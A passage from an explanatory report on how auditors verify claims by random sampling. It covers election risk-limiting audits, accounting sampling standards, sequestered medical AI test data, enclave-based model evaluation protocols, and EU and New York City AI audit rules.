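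$$\left(1-\frac{m}{2}\right)^n.$$

This is the insurer's formula for a clean run, with $m/2$ as the error rate. For a 5% margin and a 10% risk limit, it requires 91 ballots without an error. Lindeman and Stark's rule of $4.8/m$ requires 96, slightly more because it lets the audit continue after finding errors. At this margin, each ballot that overstated the lead by one vote adds 28 to the required sample.

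An insurer that kept adding claims to a disappointing sample would raise its chance of a false certificate. Election auditors also add ballots to their samples, but their tests allow for it. The clearest example is the ballot-polling audit, which suits machines that can't export a reading of each ballot. Suppose the reported winner has 60% of the vote. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots one at a time. They multiply the score by 1.18 for each vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else, which allows one percentage point of slack in the reported share. They confirm the result once the score passes 9.9.

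In a tied race the two factors average exactly 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The chance that it passes 9.9 is about one in ten, however long the auditors continue. They need 120 ballots on average if the winner's true share is 60%, and 3,860 if it is 52%. An auditor of a model could use the same kind of running test and would not have to fix the number of claims in advance.

### The record of these audits

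Colorado set a risk limit of 3% for its November 2025 election, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-limit Set for the 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). Boulder County's *2025 Coordinated Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2025) reports that 63 of the state's 64 counties run risk-limiting audits, since San Juan County already counts by hand. The state published the seed and the selection software's source code, so outsiders could recompute which ballots each county had to examine.

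The Colorado Department of State writes in *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) that no audit since 2017 has found a discrepancy caused by a faulty voting system. This is the state's own judgement of a system it oversees. Audit boards do report discrepancies, which the department lists with its staff's explanations in the *2025 Coordinated Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* (2025). It also posts the original comparison, so readers can check the explanations against it.

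Boulder County examined 289 ballots after the June 2026 primary and found no discrepancies (Boulder County, *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit*, 2026). If these were a simple random sample of the county's roughly 100,000 ballots, the machine misread at most 1.0% of them, with 95% confidence.

Other states have adopted the method with variations. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) describes the first statewide audit under two 2021 Texas laws, including its livestreamed dice rolls. The reported lead was nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million ballots. At that margin, Lindeman and Stark's rule would require checking about 40 ballots at a 10% risk limit, if officials could compare individual ballots and found no errors.

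Ten employees of the Pennsylvania Department of State, which runs the audit, rolled the dice, according to its *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). Colorado picks members of the public at random from those at the meeting to roll the dice, and staff roll only if nobody comes. Who rolls doesn't matter if the dice are fair and observers can see them clearly. Viewers of a livestream have to trust the dice and the camera, but a volunteer from the audience can at least handle the dice.

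Pennsylvania's counties also recount whole batches instead of single ballots. Georgia did the same in July 2025, and 280 of 282 batches matched the machine count exactly, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Georgia’s 2025 PSC runoff RLA confirms accurate vote count* (2025). Batches are easier to find in storage, but recounting them takes much more work. Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 random precincts.

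### Who chooses the contests

Dice rolls determine which ballots are examined, but a state official who has seen the preliminary results chooses which contests the audit must confirm. Critics in Colorado want the audit to cover the closest races. Gonzalez (2026), in *Colorado’s election audits are built on math, not politics*, responds on behalf of the state's election officials that auditing a close race only requires examining more ballots than auditing a lopsided one, and that both audits reach the same risk limit. Auditors also record the votes in every contest on the ballots they examine.

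The reply holds for the contests that the state selects, but the audit may stop too early for the others. Suppose the chosen contest has a 10% margin, so that 48 clean ballots confirm it at a 10% risk limit. If another contest on the same ballots has a 1% margin and the wrong winner, those 48 ballots could all be clean with probability 0.79. The extra marks the auditors recorded would then be very weak evidence about the closer contest.

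Colorado's rule limits this freedom without removing it. The Secretary of State must audit at least one statewide contest and at least one other contest in each county, must consider how close the races are, and may order additional audits. In the insurer's case, this would be like letting someone choose which kinds of claim to certify after seeing the company's own figures but before the random draw.

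### Checking that the list is complete

The audit covers only ballots on the manifest. Lindeman and Stark describe an election with 10,000 ballots, in which the reported winner has 4,000 votes and the runner-up 3,500. Suppose the county had lost another 600 ballots for the runner-up before it wrote the manifest. The runner-up really won by 100 votes, but even a full hand count of the remaining ballots would confirm the wrong result.

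Lindeman and Stark therefore want separate evidence, possibly from a compliance audit, that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. They warn that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" without it.

Each Colorado county must keep its manifest independently of the voting system and confirm that the number of machine readings equals the number of ballot cards listed on the manifest. The county stores the ballots in sealed containers and logs everyone who handles them. When the auditors fetch a sampled ballot, they compare the container's seal with the log. Lindeman and Stark also recommend counting all the ballots in each sampled batch, because a wrong batch size would distort the draw.

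Boulder County separately checks that it counted no more votes than ballots and received no more ballots than it has eligible voters. These checks can expose extra ballots but not lost ones. To find lost ballots, a county has to rely on its seals and logs, or compare the stored ballots with its record of who returned a ballot.

Gonzalez argues that corporations need outside auditors because corporations create the records being audited, whereas in an election voters create the ballots. This gives election audits an advantage over audits of an insurer, which writes much of its own claims file. But counties still store the ballots and compile the manifest, so they could lose records even though they can't easily invent a voter.

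### What accountants do with a company's books

An accountant who audits a listed company works with records that the company wrote, but the auditor selects which items to test. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates these audits. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected, and the sample should be one that can be expected to be representative.

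The standard lets auditors use "haphazard" selection, in which they pick items without a deliberate pattern, instead of random numbers. It treats statistical and nonstatistical sampling as equally acceptable when properly applied. A haphazard sample protects against a company that would choose its own best invoices, but it doesn't support a confidence level, because nobody knows how likely the auditor was to pick each item. Outsiders also can't recompute the selection the way observers of a Colorado audit can.

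One example in the standard is nearly a binomial certificate. An auditor tests whether staff followed a required procedure, such as approving payments, and tolerates a failure rate of 5%. If 60 items show no failures, the auditor may accept the risk that the true rate is above 5%. By the insurer's formula, 60 random items with no failures certify a failure rate of at most 4.9% at 95% confidence. If there are two or more failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer failures about 42% of the time.

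The rule for missing documents is close to counting hidden cases as failures. When an auditor testing procedures can't examine a selected item, the auditor should ordinarily count it as a failure and consider why it couldn't be examined. When testing amounts of money, the auditor may leave an item unexamined if treating it as wrong would not change the conclusion. Otherwise the auditor should look for other evidence and consider whether the missing documents cast doubt on the managers' honesty.

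Accountants look for missing entries by sampling from a source that would include them, and an auditor of the insurer could do the same. Accountants sample later payments to look for purchases that a company left out of its debts, and shipping documents to look for unrecorded sales.

Even so, an accounting sample rarely has to support a conclusion alone. An appendix to the standard gives a model for combining evidence:

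$$TD = \frac{AR}{IR \times CR \times AP}.$$

$TD$ is the risk the auditor can accept from the sample, and $AR$ is the acceptable risk for the whole audit. $IR$ is how prone the accounts are to error before any controls or checks. $CR$ is the chance that an error escapes the company's own controls, and $AP$ is the chance that it escapes the auditor's other checks.

With $AR = 5\%$, $IR = 100\%$, $CR = 50\%$ and $AP = 30\%$, the sample may carry a risk of 33%. For the insurer's 1% error rate, that would cut the required number of clean claims from 299 to 110. But this reduction depends on the auditor's own estimates of the other risks, and multiplying them assumes that the checks fail independently. A manager trying to deceive the auditor may defeat several checks at once. The PCAOB presents the model as an aid to planning, not as a complete formula, and cautions that risk levels used for sampling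 in other fields may not suit accounting.

### Separating medical test data from training data

Developers of medical AI need many patient images for training, and testers need similar images that the developers have never seen. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a publicly funded American collection that began with COVID-19 scans, divides incoming images between the two uses. Images from about 80% of patients go into an open collection that researchers can download. MIDRC keeps the rest in a sequestered collection for evaluating algorithms.

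MIDRC assigns whole patients, so that one person's scans can't appear in both parts of the split, and stratifies the split so that both parts have a similar mix of age, sex, race and other characteristics. The developer therefore doesn't choose or hold the test cases. But a statistical certificate based on them would apply only to the population of patients whose hospitals contributed images. Because both parts come from the same hospitals, a good score is weak evidence of how a model would perform at a hospital that contributed none. The kidney-disease models discussed earlier lost most of their coverage when they were moved to new hospitals in this way.

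Manufacturers can also keep test data in house. In its 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises manufacturers that reuse test cases to draw them at random from a larger database that grows over time, and to limit how often they use each case. They should also log all access to the data and use a firewall to keep the algorithm's developers from learning anything beyond summary results.

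These controls reduce the leakage that gradually makes a sealed test set unreliable. Unlike MIDRC's split, they leave the prover in charge of the data, so the FDA must rely on the company's logs and on its own power to request records.

### Running the test where neither side can look

If the developer won't hand over its model and the auditor won't hand over the test data, somebody or something else has to bring them together. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, built a platform for testing language models that supports five arrangements. In the first three, one participant sees what another wants to hide:

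- The developer runs the model on its own servers and receives the test questions. The data owner must trust it not to train on them.
- The data owner runs a model whose weights are public. Everyone else must trust the owner to run the test properly.
- A third party receives both the model and the data, and both sides must trust it.

The other two arrangements replace much of that trust with technology. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory and shuts out even the machine's operator. The developer and the data owner send encrypted files to the enclave, which decrypts them, runs the test and releases the result. Alternatively, they can run the test jointly using secure multiparty computation, which Arc also uses, and exchange encrypted messages throughout.

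Rajore and colleagues measured the time per test item on Nvidia H100 graphics processors. Each figure is in milliseconds and comes from ten sample runs.

| Model | Third party | Enclave | Joint computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (language) | 1.37 | 1.61 | 1,322 |
| Airavata (language) | 8.32 | 8.45 | 12,157 |
| Llama 2 7B (language) | 52.98 | 53.54 | 12,269 |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 329 |

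The enclave added between 1% and 18% to the running time. Joint computation took between 230 and 1,460 times as long as using the third party. Testing Llama 2 on 5,153 items this way also required about 199 terabytes of traffic, or nearly 39 gigabytes per item. For the insurer's 299 claims, at the same length of about 100 tokens each, that would mean an hour of computing and 11.5 terabytes of traffic. This would be manageable for an annual audit, though longer claims files would require more time and traffic.

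Another weakness of the joint method is that its efficient version protects secrets only if both sides run the agreed program faithfully, which matters when the prover may cheat. Versions without that assumption exist, but the measurements above don't cover them.

### From an enclave to a certificate

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, work out how an enclave can also convince people who were not present. Their protocol relies on remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software running inside it. The steps are:

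1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the audit program and the test data.
2. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs a statement that links the key to that software.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the software with the published version. The developer then encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the program and the data.
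4. The enclave decrypts the files and runs the audit program in a sandbox, a sealed-off area from which malicious code can't alter the rest of the process. The program outputs a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a record that links the result to hashes of the model, the program and the data. The enclave publishes this record in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave checks that its hash matches the log and signs each answer.

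The last step addresses the risk that a company certifies one model and deploys another. It ties the certificate to the model in service, but this requires running every customer's query in protected hardware.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processor. Running it there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 2.2 times the $2.61 on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores and 48 times the $0.12 on a graphics processor. The paper gives the second ratio as 21.7, but by its own prices that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave.

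At 1.84 tokens a second, testing 299 claims of 1,000 tokens each would take about 45 hours and cost about $17. Measurements from *TRUCE* suggest that most of the delay comes from the lack of a graphics processor, since an enclave on an H100 ran at almost full speed. Schnabl and colleagues give a much more cautious estimate, expecting a production version with such hardware to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary graphics processing.

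Limited memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU and the full version 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. The protocol can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, and they suggest treating the compressed model's audit as a valid approximation for the original. That isn't enough for a statistical certificate, because the bound covers only the model that was tested, and a gap of seven points would far exceed an error limit of 1%.

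### Who still has to be honest

Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust its maker, which in this prototype is Amazon. Amazon signs the attestations, and someone who extracted the signing key could forge any result. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on protected hardware from other makers, including attacks that tamper with memory or infer secrets from encrypted data. Because the attestation identifies the software version, users can at least reject versions with known faults.

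The parties could run the audit on hardware from several makers, and each reader could then choose which signature to trust. This makes a forged result harder to pass off, but it puts a copy of the model and the test data on every maker's hardware, so breaking one enclave is enough to leak both.

Anyone relying on the certificate must also trust whoever deposits the data. A hash in the public log shows which file the enclave used, but not how the cases in it were chosen. If the insurer removes the claims its model got wrong and deposits the remaining 299, the enclave will still sign a perfect score.

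To catch a dishonest data owner, Rajore and colleagues use the same commit-and-open check as NoCherry, except that the auditor picks the items. The owner must publish a single commitment for both the audit and the test, to prevent it from showing the auditor a good dataset and then testing on a poor one. If the test runs as a joint computation, the owner must also give a zero-knowledge proof that the test used the committed data. An enclave can instead open the commitment and check the data directly.

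An enclave could also do the sampling. The insurer would load its entire committed claims file into it, a public random value would select 299 claims, and the auditor's experts would see only those. This would keep the secrecy of escrow and prevent the insurer from influencing the draw. The auditor would still need the accountant's checks for claims that never entered the file.

### What AI law requires

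Annex VII of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies when a developer needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test datasets, remotely if necessary, but only as far as its task requires. It can demand more evidence or further tests from the developer. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself.

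The annex doesn't specify where the data for those tests should come from. A notified body could draw fresh cases after the developer has finalized its model, which would support a certificate. It could also rerun the developer's own test set, but that would mostly check whether the developer calculated its results correctly. Under the 2024 text, assessment by a notified body mainly concerns biometric systems. Developers of most other listed high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, assess their own products.

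New York City's Local Law 144 lets an employer use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates or scores across sexes and ethnic groups. Under the city's rules, the data should come from real use of the tool, by this employer or others. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on an audit with other employers' data only if it contributed its own. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, and the summary must explain how the test data were obtained.

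These rules specify the kind of data but don't require the auditor to draw it or check that it is complete. An employer or vendor can supply the data, and the auditor may exclude from the comparison any group that makes up less than 2% of it. The prover can therefore still control the data, even though the auditor's calculations are independent.

A more basic gap in the law is that few employers appear to publish audit reports. In 2024, Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its software falls outside the definition and publish nothing. An outsider can't tell such an employer from one that ignored the law or one that withheld a bad result. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and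 found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.
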